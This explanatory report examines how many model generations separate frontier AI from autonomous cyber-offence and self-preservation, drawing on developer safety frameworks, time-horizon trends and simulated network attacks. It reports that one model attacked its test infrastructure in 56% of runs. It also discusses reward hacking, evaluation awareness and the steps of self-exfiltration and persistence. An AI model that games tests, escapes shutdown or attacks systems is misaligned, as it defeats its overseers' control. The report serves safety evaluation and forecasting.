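# How Many Model Generations Separate Frontier AI from Autonomous Cyber-Offence and Self-Preservation

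## What counts as a generation, a threshold and self-preservation

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Since 2023, companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and set out the precautions each would require. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea and later counted twelve developers with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two of the dangers behind these policies are autonomous cyber-offence, in which a model attacks computer systems without human direction, and self-preservation, in which a model keeps itself running against its operators' wishes. One way to express how far off these dangers are is to count how many model generations it would take to reach them.

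Regulation has made the question practical. METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that follows the template defines at least one level of danger that its current models have not reached, and estimates when its models will reach it.

Any estimate of the number of generations depends on what counts as a new generation, what level of ability counts as the threshold, and whether self-preservation refers to what a model can do or what it tends to do.

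### Four ways to count a generation

A generation usually means the step from one model to its successor, but version numbers don't settle how many generations separate two models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. They are one generation apart if we count major versions (the number before the decimal point), but at least three if we count new releases, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came in between. The count could be as high as nine if each decimal along the way was a separate model.

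Since version numbers are partly a commercial choice, some evaluators instead count training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. They usually mean "effective" compute, which also accounts for better methods. A developer that triples its computing and triples the efficiency of its algorithms has increased effective compute ninefold. Under METR's template, developers run light tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic decided in October 2024 to run its full assessment at every fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, gives a worked example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, it would double about four times between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, equivalent to two fourfold increases.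 The example does not measure OpenAI's training, and outsiders seldom have the figures they would need to do so.

Models also keep changing after pre-training, the first phase, in which a network learns from large amounts of text and other data. Developers refine the result in further rounds of post-training, and each saved state along the way is called a checkpoint. The European Commission, in guidelines that METR quotes, treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. This rule is awkward for forecasting, because post-training could raise a model's ability a great deal without adding to the count of new models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote of large reinforcement-learning runs, a kind of training by trial and reward, for "future versions of Astra". Some steps in OpenAI's current numbering may therefore be further training of an existing model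 rather than a new pre-training run.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model in full before outside users first get access. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version can do meaningfully more and the gain might undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. This ties the count of generations to ability, which a forecast needs, but the company alone judges which gains are meaningful.

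Counting public releases can overstate or understate the number of model generations. Anthropic wrote when it launched Claude Fable 5 that it and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the two product names represent one generation. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic held a more capable model it did not plan to release, which a count of public releases would miss. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "model generations" as a unit in a footnote but does not explain the term.

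For outsiders, major versions and new releases remain the workable units. A figure needs one or the other attached, since "two generations" might otherwise mean a few months or more than two years. These are the models that matter most to the question:

| Model | Developer | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Open only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure |
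| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Between April and August 2026 | One underlying model; Fable 5 is the generally available product |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By August 2026 | OpenAI's point of comparison for GPT-6 Astra |
| "Model 2" | Anthropic | Disclosed August 2026 | Internal, with no release planned at that date |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | In preparation for release on 1 September |
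| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | After mid-August 2026 | Successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Released |

### How a cyberattack unfolds

Security specialists often describe a cyberattack as a chain of seven stages, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI, drawing on more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. It illustrates each stage with examples.

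1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target. People asked AI systems about published software flaws and about the staff of defence organisations.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares the tools, for instance by adding encryption to an existing piece of malicious software.
3. Delivery: the tool reaches the victim, often through a deceptive email. Some attackers wanted help making theirs more persuasive.
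4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a weakness in the target's software or configuration to get in.
5. Installation: the attacker plants something that will stay, such as a plug-in that loads silently with the victim's email program.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for sending instructions to the captured machine.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as copying out the contents of an email account.

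In almost all of this, people ran the operation and the AI helped with parts of it. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the models of the time mainly added speed and scale to what attackers could already do. An autonomous attack differs because one system has to carry out every step, notice when a step fails, and find an alternative. A model could be excellent at exploitation and still be unable to navigate the network once inside.

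Most of the specialist vocabulary concerns exploitation. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, and an exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to gain access or control. When maintainers learn of a flaw, they can issue a patch, and the exploit then works only on machines whose owners have not updated. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. The owners of a hardened system have fixed its known flaws and added further layers of protection. One such layer is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program such as a web browser runs untrusted code.

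Finding a zero-day can take months of expert research, and that expense has helped limit advanced attacks to well-funded groups. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main cyber danger of frontier AI is that it could lower the cost of attack stages that used to be slow and difficult. This economic argument holds even if a person directs every attack. Developers' thresholds combine concerns about cheaper attacks and unattended ones in different proportions.

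### The developers' cyber thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included such levels since December 2023. The top two are High and Critical.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. For Critical, OpenAI has two alternative conditions, which it repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

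- Exploit-building: with no human stepping in, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Whole attacks: from nothing more than a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The definition of High already includes automation, and Critical mostly adds harder targets and more novel methods. "Autonomous cyber-offence" could therefore refer to at least two thresholds, one of them well short of Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. The two conditions for Critical are also far from equivalent. A model can meet the exploit-building condition before anyone has watched it run an attack from start to finish, and OpenAI cited exploit-building when it explained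 its September 2026 ruling that GPT-6 Astra is Critical. Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold does not depend on autonomy or zero-days, so a model could qualify even if a human directed the whole attack. A model that broke into systems unaided might not qualify if the likely damage were small. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to trigger when a model might reach the full level before its next assessment. An alert is therefore the kind of forecast this report considers, made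 over a single assessment interval.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does list a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the wording comes from a policy that Anthropic completely rewrote on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum's publication. According to the critical commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, even in the October 2024 version Anthropic said only that cyber operations would "require significant investigation".

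Anthropic tests its models for cyber offence despite the absence of a threshold. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic covers cyber offence in the one it publishes, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that sorts models into tiers. The company assessed Mythos 5 under both documents, according to that model's system card, the technical account that accompanies a release. In a later system card, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, points out that offensive cyber has no chapter or formal rating in the assessment, yet accounts for more of the change since the previous edition than anything else.

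Firms across the industry agree more than these three cases suggest. The Frontier Model Forum compared six member firms as of January 2026 and found two recurring ideas: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out an attack from end to end without human intervention. Nearly every firm treated the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Several specified well-protected targets, although the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good protection. Meta's wording is among the more concrete, describing a target that a tester could build. The first of its three cyber thresholds is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, with fully patched software and logins that require more than a password.

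The August 2025 version of METR's template sets a more measurable threshold for cyber-offence. A model crosses it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The underlying concern is damaging attacks that cost no more than hiring human specialists. Testers can check whether a model meets the eight-hour threshold and plot progress towards it, but using it means assuming that long puzzles are a good proxy for real attacks. The Forum advises judging from accumulated evidence rather than any single test, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

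Measuring how far a model is from a threshold is even harder than saying whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's first policy contained a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep models from reaching a dangerous level between one round of tests and the next. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024, conceding that its techniques could not yield confident predictions of this sort. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities, according to the risk report that Axios quoted.

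### Self-preservation: ability and inclination

"Self-preservation" can mean an ability or an inclination, and each needs separate evidence. Self-preservation ability is the set of skills a model would need to copy itself, obtain computing power and stay running. Self-preservation inclination is the tendency to use those skills, or to resist shutdown, without being asked. "Inclination" describes a model's behaviour across many trials and does not imply a fear of death or an inner wish.

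The ability has four parts. A model needs money and compute, so it must either rent servers, which involves accounts, payments and identity checks, or take over machines that belong to someone else. It must obtain its own weights, the large files of learned numbers that make up the model. It must install them, along with the program that lets it act, on hardware powerful enough to run them. The last part is persistence, which means the copy must survive restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to find it and switch it off. Self-replication is a narrower term for getting a working copy of the model and its agent program running on another machine, even if that copy doesn't last.

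The hard part of self-replication differs from model to model. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, taking the weights would require a serious break-in to the developer's guarded servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the remaining obstacles are hardware, money and the ability to keep running. Self-preservation also overlaps with cyber-offence, because breaking into a server, installing software there and keeping a channel open are stages of an ordinary attack. Progress in hacking therefore makes part of self-replication easier, though it helps less with earning money or passing an identity check. Google DeepMind points out that the security that keeps thieves away from model weights also guards against a model exfiltrating itself.

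Testers measure the ability to self-preserve and the inclination to do so differently. To measure ability, they tell a model to copy itself and see how far it gets. To measure inclination, they give it an unrelated task, arrange for shutdown or replacement to threaten that task, and watch what it does. Success in the ability test doesn't show what a model would do uninstructed, and a model that tries to avoid shutdown in the inclination test may be unable to survive outside it. METR's template also separates the two, listing self-replication as a capability and harmful resistance to goal modification as a propensity, the usual technical term for an inclination.

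Ability and inclination can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. OpenAI built a test around very hard hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger hacker, never tried. The test measured cheating on a task rather than escaping shutdown, so it provides little evidence about self-preservation, but it does show that a model's inclinations can't be inferred from its skills alone.

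Developers' safety arguments rely on either what a model is able to do or what it is inclined to do. Anthropic expects that the case for trusting a model in sensitive work can at first rest heavily on what the model is unable to do. As this becomes harder to show, it expects the case to depend more on evidence about propensities, together with monitoring and restrictions. For its early-warning level on misalignment, Google DeepMind is willing to accept a model that is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. If ability keeps growing, safety will depend on inclination, which is harder to establish than ability.

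The current frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no threshold for self-replication. OpenAI's August 2026 description of its framework's scope lists biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not self-replication. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint, which would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. The company reasoned that the ability, at the level originally set, would not justify the next tier of protection. The July 2026 thresholds do not include the checkpoint. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the 2024 version also narrowed "containment", which had covered a model stealing its own weights, to "security" against human thieves.

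The remaining thresholds cover related concepts. Google DeepMind has a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its own deployment, and can get round basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends equally on a model's capacity for subterfuge and on how much access and trust people have given it. A model could reach either level without being able to rent a server. At least one leading developer has published a threshold for cyber-offence and declared that a model has crossed it, but anyone who wants to count generations to self-preservation has to define a threshold first.

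### How test conditions change the result

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model tries again. Each attempt has a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments. Testers can get a better score from the same model by improving the scaffold or raising the budget, so an apparent gain between generations may partly come from better scaffolding. Efforts to draw out a model's full ability are called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers have no common standard for elicitation, which makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's.

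The test setting matters too. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the model must recover a hidden string of text. These puzzles are easy to score, but the testers tell the model exactly what to look for, and its training data may include published solutions. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack through many linked steps. It is closer to a real operation, although it may well have no defenders.

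Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers had. Commercial models have safeguards: training that makes them refuse harmful requests, filters that block suspicious exchanges, and monitors that can halt a task. Developers often test a model first without these safeguards, to learn the most it could do, and then with them, to learn how much an ordinary user could get from it. OpenAI's published exploit results for GPT-6 Astra reflect Daybreak Blue, the special access it grants for defensive work, and not the default product. Scores from a model without safeguards are the right ones for judging ability, but they are a poor guide to what a criminal with a normal account can achieve. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

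The model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always show its systems will not commit sabotage, partly because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This problem, called evaluation awareness, most affects studies of inclination, because a model that detects the observation need only behave well until the experiment ends.

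## How long a task models can finish alone

METR's eight-hour cyber threshold assumes that testers can measure a model's ability in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced this measure for software tasks in March 2025, and two other groups have since applied it to hacking. Each model gets a single figure, so testers can plot the best models by release date and calculate the doubling time, which is how many months the best horizon takes to double.

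A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed experts to a trend

Testers start by timing people on each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, according to its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

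People also fail some of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks. They report that a task typically had about four human attempts, and that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, inside a scaffold and with a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff check for reward hacking, in which a model gets the program to record a success without properly doing the task, and rescore those runs.

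Next comes the curve. METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. A more able model has a higher α. The log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

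GPT-5 makes a convenient worked example. Its published horizons, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted from METR's evaluation, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to recover the curve:

1. Convert both lengths to doublings from one minute. 137 minutes is 7.10 doublings and 25 minutes is 4.64.
2. Find the slope. The log-odds drop by 1.39 over the 2.45 doublings between the two points, so β is about 0.565.
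3. Find the level. Since α/β equals 7.10, α is about 4.01.
4. Read off any other length. An eight-hour task is 8.91 doublings, which gives log-odds of −1.02 and a success rate of about 26%.

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is roughly half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

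The last step is to estimate the trend. If the best horizon grows exponentially, then after m months it equals its starting value times 2^(m/D), where D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line whose slope gives D. For example, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025. GPT-5 came out just under four months later with a horizon about 1.5 times as long, or 0.57 of a doubling, which implies a doubling time of about six and a half months. Two models are too few to estimate a trend reliably, so testers fit the line to a longer series of models that each led the field when they were released. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the results rather than an assumption of the statistical model.

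### The three series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported its measurements in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, ran a study of offensive hacking, and The Decoder reported its main results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR has the longest-running series of measurements, but its tasks are mostly software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity.

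| | AISI | Lyptus Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Narrow hacking tasks, the longest 12 hours | 291 offensive hacking tasks | 228 mostly software tasks until May 2026; newer, harder tasks in November 2026 |
| Human times | Timed for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | Study with ten security professionals | Timed for 71% of the 228; mostly estimates in the November set |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 2 million, with one rerun at 10 million | Varies; staff check that the budget was sufficient |
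| Success level | 80% | 50% | 50% and 80% |
| Doubling time | 8 months (November 2025 estimate); 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) |

In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking websites. AISI found that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

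AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7, which raises the implied yearly growth in models' time horizon from almost threefold to almost sixfold. AISI describes this as an acceleration, though the two estimates cover different periods. The eight-month figure, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is an upper bound on the doubling time as the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The new estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

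Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI received did better than the first, including on simulated networks, so part of the gain came without a new model release.

In June 2025 Sean Peters, whose work led to the founding of Lyptus, applied METR's method to five existing hacking benchmarks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later summarised the results as a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the day. Peters listed weaknesses in that work, including that the models got only one attempt at each task. He then ran the larger study with ten security practitioners, which he describes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software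 engineering*, a report to his funders.

In the larger study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had time horizons of about three hours. If horizons had doubled every 5.7 months, the best models of June 2025 would have had horizons of about 70 minutes, more than ten times Peters's earlier figure. The two studies nearly agree on how fast horizons grow but disagree widely on how long they are. Comparisons with a fixed threshold depend on the length, which is less reliable than the growth rate.

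In the Lyptus series, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about 5.7 months, which is one doubling at the recent rate. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, names GLM-5 as the open-weight model compared. The delay matters for misuse because developers can't monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

The time horizons in METR's series have also been growing faster. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that software horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold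 growth in a year. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Press coverage was less precise. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks of about a working week.

In all three series, the recent doubling time is at most about 60% of the older one. This agreement is good evidence that the acceleration doesn't come from one group's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence that time horizons measure the right thing, because all three groups use METR's method and test many of the same models.

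### How much the human times matter

Errors in the human completion times carry over into every time horizon calculated from them. With only a handful of attempts per task, chance can skew the times, and the experts who estimate missing times may guess badly. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. But METR also discards failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

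In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how these uncertainties affect METR's results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

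If every task really takes people twice as long as the testers believe, then every model's horizon doubles too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up by one doubling without changing its slope. Because horizons are growing so fast, an error in their level also matters less in practice. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth at METR's latest rate.

Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though outsiders lack the data to check. If it did, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. Because recent models are the ones that solve long tasks, their horizons would then be longer than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster.

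Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement. They estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, whereas METR assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. The relation was close to linear over most of the range, but between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were barely harder for AI. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

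The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result makes it harder to convert doublings into generations, because a modest improvement could carry a model across the flat stretch in one release. On METR's 50% measure, the best models had left that stretch by the spring of 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then. The 80% horizons were lower and stayed in the range longer, with GPT-5's still at 25 minutes. AISI's trend uses the 80% level, so if hacking tasks behave like software tasks, some of its early growth may have required only modest improvements. Nobody has published the same analysis for AISI's suite.

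### The price of a token cap

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years under the same conditions, but it acknowledges that the limit understates what current models can do. On its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit understates their abilities more than those of older models, and may also understate how much models have improved.

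Lyptus measured the effect of a larger token budget directly. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a gain of about 1.8 doublings. On the Lyptus trend, that equals ten months of progress, with no further training. Some of the gain may be due to luck, because Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A second attempt sometimes succeeds even with the same budget, and the tasks the model had already completed could not become failures because they were not rerun.

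Even so, the result weakens the link between time horizons and model generations. An attacker who pays for five times as many tokens may get today's model to complete tasks that the published trend predicts only for a later one. Thresholds should be assessed at the budget a serious attacker would use, and a government or a large criminal group could afford far more than two million tokens per attempt.

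### When models solve the whole suite

A horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% or 80%, and testers need failures to locate it. If a model solves every task, shifting the curve towards longer tasks always makes that perfect score more likely, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. Testers can then conclude only that the true horizon probably lies beyond the lengths the suite covers well, and they call the suite saturated. If the model fails once or twice, the formula gives a finite horizon, but the estimate depends largely on those one or two tasks.

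Without a token cap, success rates across AISI's suite of hacking tasks are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

If we treat the six tasks with perfect results as a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model able to solve only half of such tasks would solve all six less than 2% of the time. A model able to solve 70% of them would do so about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out. The six results are therefore good evidence that the 50% horizon exceeds eight hours. On their own, they don't establish whether the 80% horizon, which AISI uses for its headline trend, also does.

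METR ran into the same difficulty with software. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had come out only two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. The central estimates imply that the horizon doubled in two months, while the bottom of the interval implies almost no progress. By May, METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

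Testers can respond by making the test harder or by restricting the model. AISI caps tokens, which produces enough failures to fit a curve, but the result then describes a model working on a small token budget. METR chose harder tasks, which allowed it to report 27 hours in November. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive, and Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore relies less on measured human times than the two-hour figure for GPT-5 did.

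METR's own cyber threshold is a time horizon of eight hours at the 50% level, and models can be compared with it despite the saturation. GPT-5.3 Codex passed eight hours in the Lyptus study with the larger token budget, and Mythos Preview did so in AISI's suite with the smaller one. If the human times are accurate, models had crossed this threshold by the spring of 2026, at least one major version before GPT-6 Astra. Thresholds that mention hardened targets, such as OpenAI's Critical, are harder to compare with a time horizon because these suites contain no hardened real-world systems.

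### What a self-contained task leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be fair to both people and models. Each task comes with full instructions, needs no outside knowledge of a project, and has a result that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

Hacking puzzles are tidy in the same way, because the model knows that a weakness exists, which system contains it, and what counts as success. They mostly test exploitation, which is one of the seven stages of an attack. AISI says its tasks cover only some of the relevant skills, and that its results don't show how models would fare against defended systems.

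Unreliability also matters more in long operations. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 80% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack, the model gets through all ten only 11% of the time. A failed attempt at a puzzle usually just uses up tokens, but on a live network it may set off an alarm, and the defenders may close the route before the model can try again.

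In other respects, the measure may understate what attackers can do. Criminals who can try thousands of companies don't need to succeed half the time. METR also doesn't count work as a long task if people could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour problems, and a search through a large body of text for a few hidden items doesn't count as a long task either. Much of the search for software flaws is similar, so an attacker could get through a very large search by dividing it among many copies of a model with a modest time horizon.

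The gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work appears large in AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their models' performance on real internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The same discount may not apply to hacking, where success is often easy to recognise because, for example, the attacker either has the password or doesn't. Still, Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read a horizon from a puzzle suite as hours of real operational work.

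Judgement may be the larger obstacle for a model that has to plan its own campaign. METR's November tests included open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations good enough for METR to use, and none managed it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest and was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time. The timed suites therefore offer little evidence about the kind of planning that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

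These suites also test only attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* cautions that offence-only tests, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, omit how AI helps defenders. A model that can solve a twelve-hour puzzle can also help a company find the same weakness before an attacker does. The attacker would then be much less likely to succeed, but the model's measured time horizon would be the same. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber tests, which would let it measure some of that difference.

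## Attacks on simulated company networks

An intruder who breaks into a company's network usually lands on a machine of little value and has to cross several others to reach anything worth stealing. A cyber range simulates such a network. The model gets a goal but doesn't know the network's layout. It has to plan a route, use what it finds on one machine, such as a password, to get into the next, and try something else when a route is blocked.

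A model can have the technical skills for every step of an attack on a simulated company network and still fail to carry it out. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built a benchmark of linked scenarios for that reason. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that commonly do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching operation, or repair their own errors.

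AISI has built a series of increasingly difficult ranges since its early puzzle suites. Between April and November 2026, the best models went from occasionally finishing the easiest range to finishing the hardest one every time.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery, and part of the attack goes through ordinary office IT. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and AISI has built in a chain of weaknesses for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and AISI does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

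Because the steps are fixed, testers can see how far a failed attempt got, which they can't do with a puzzle scored pass or fail. AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours. Both are longer than the longest task in AISI's puzzle suite.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before at the same budget. The best single attempt reached step 22.

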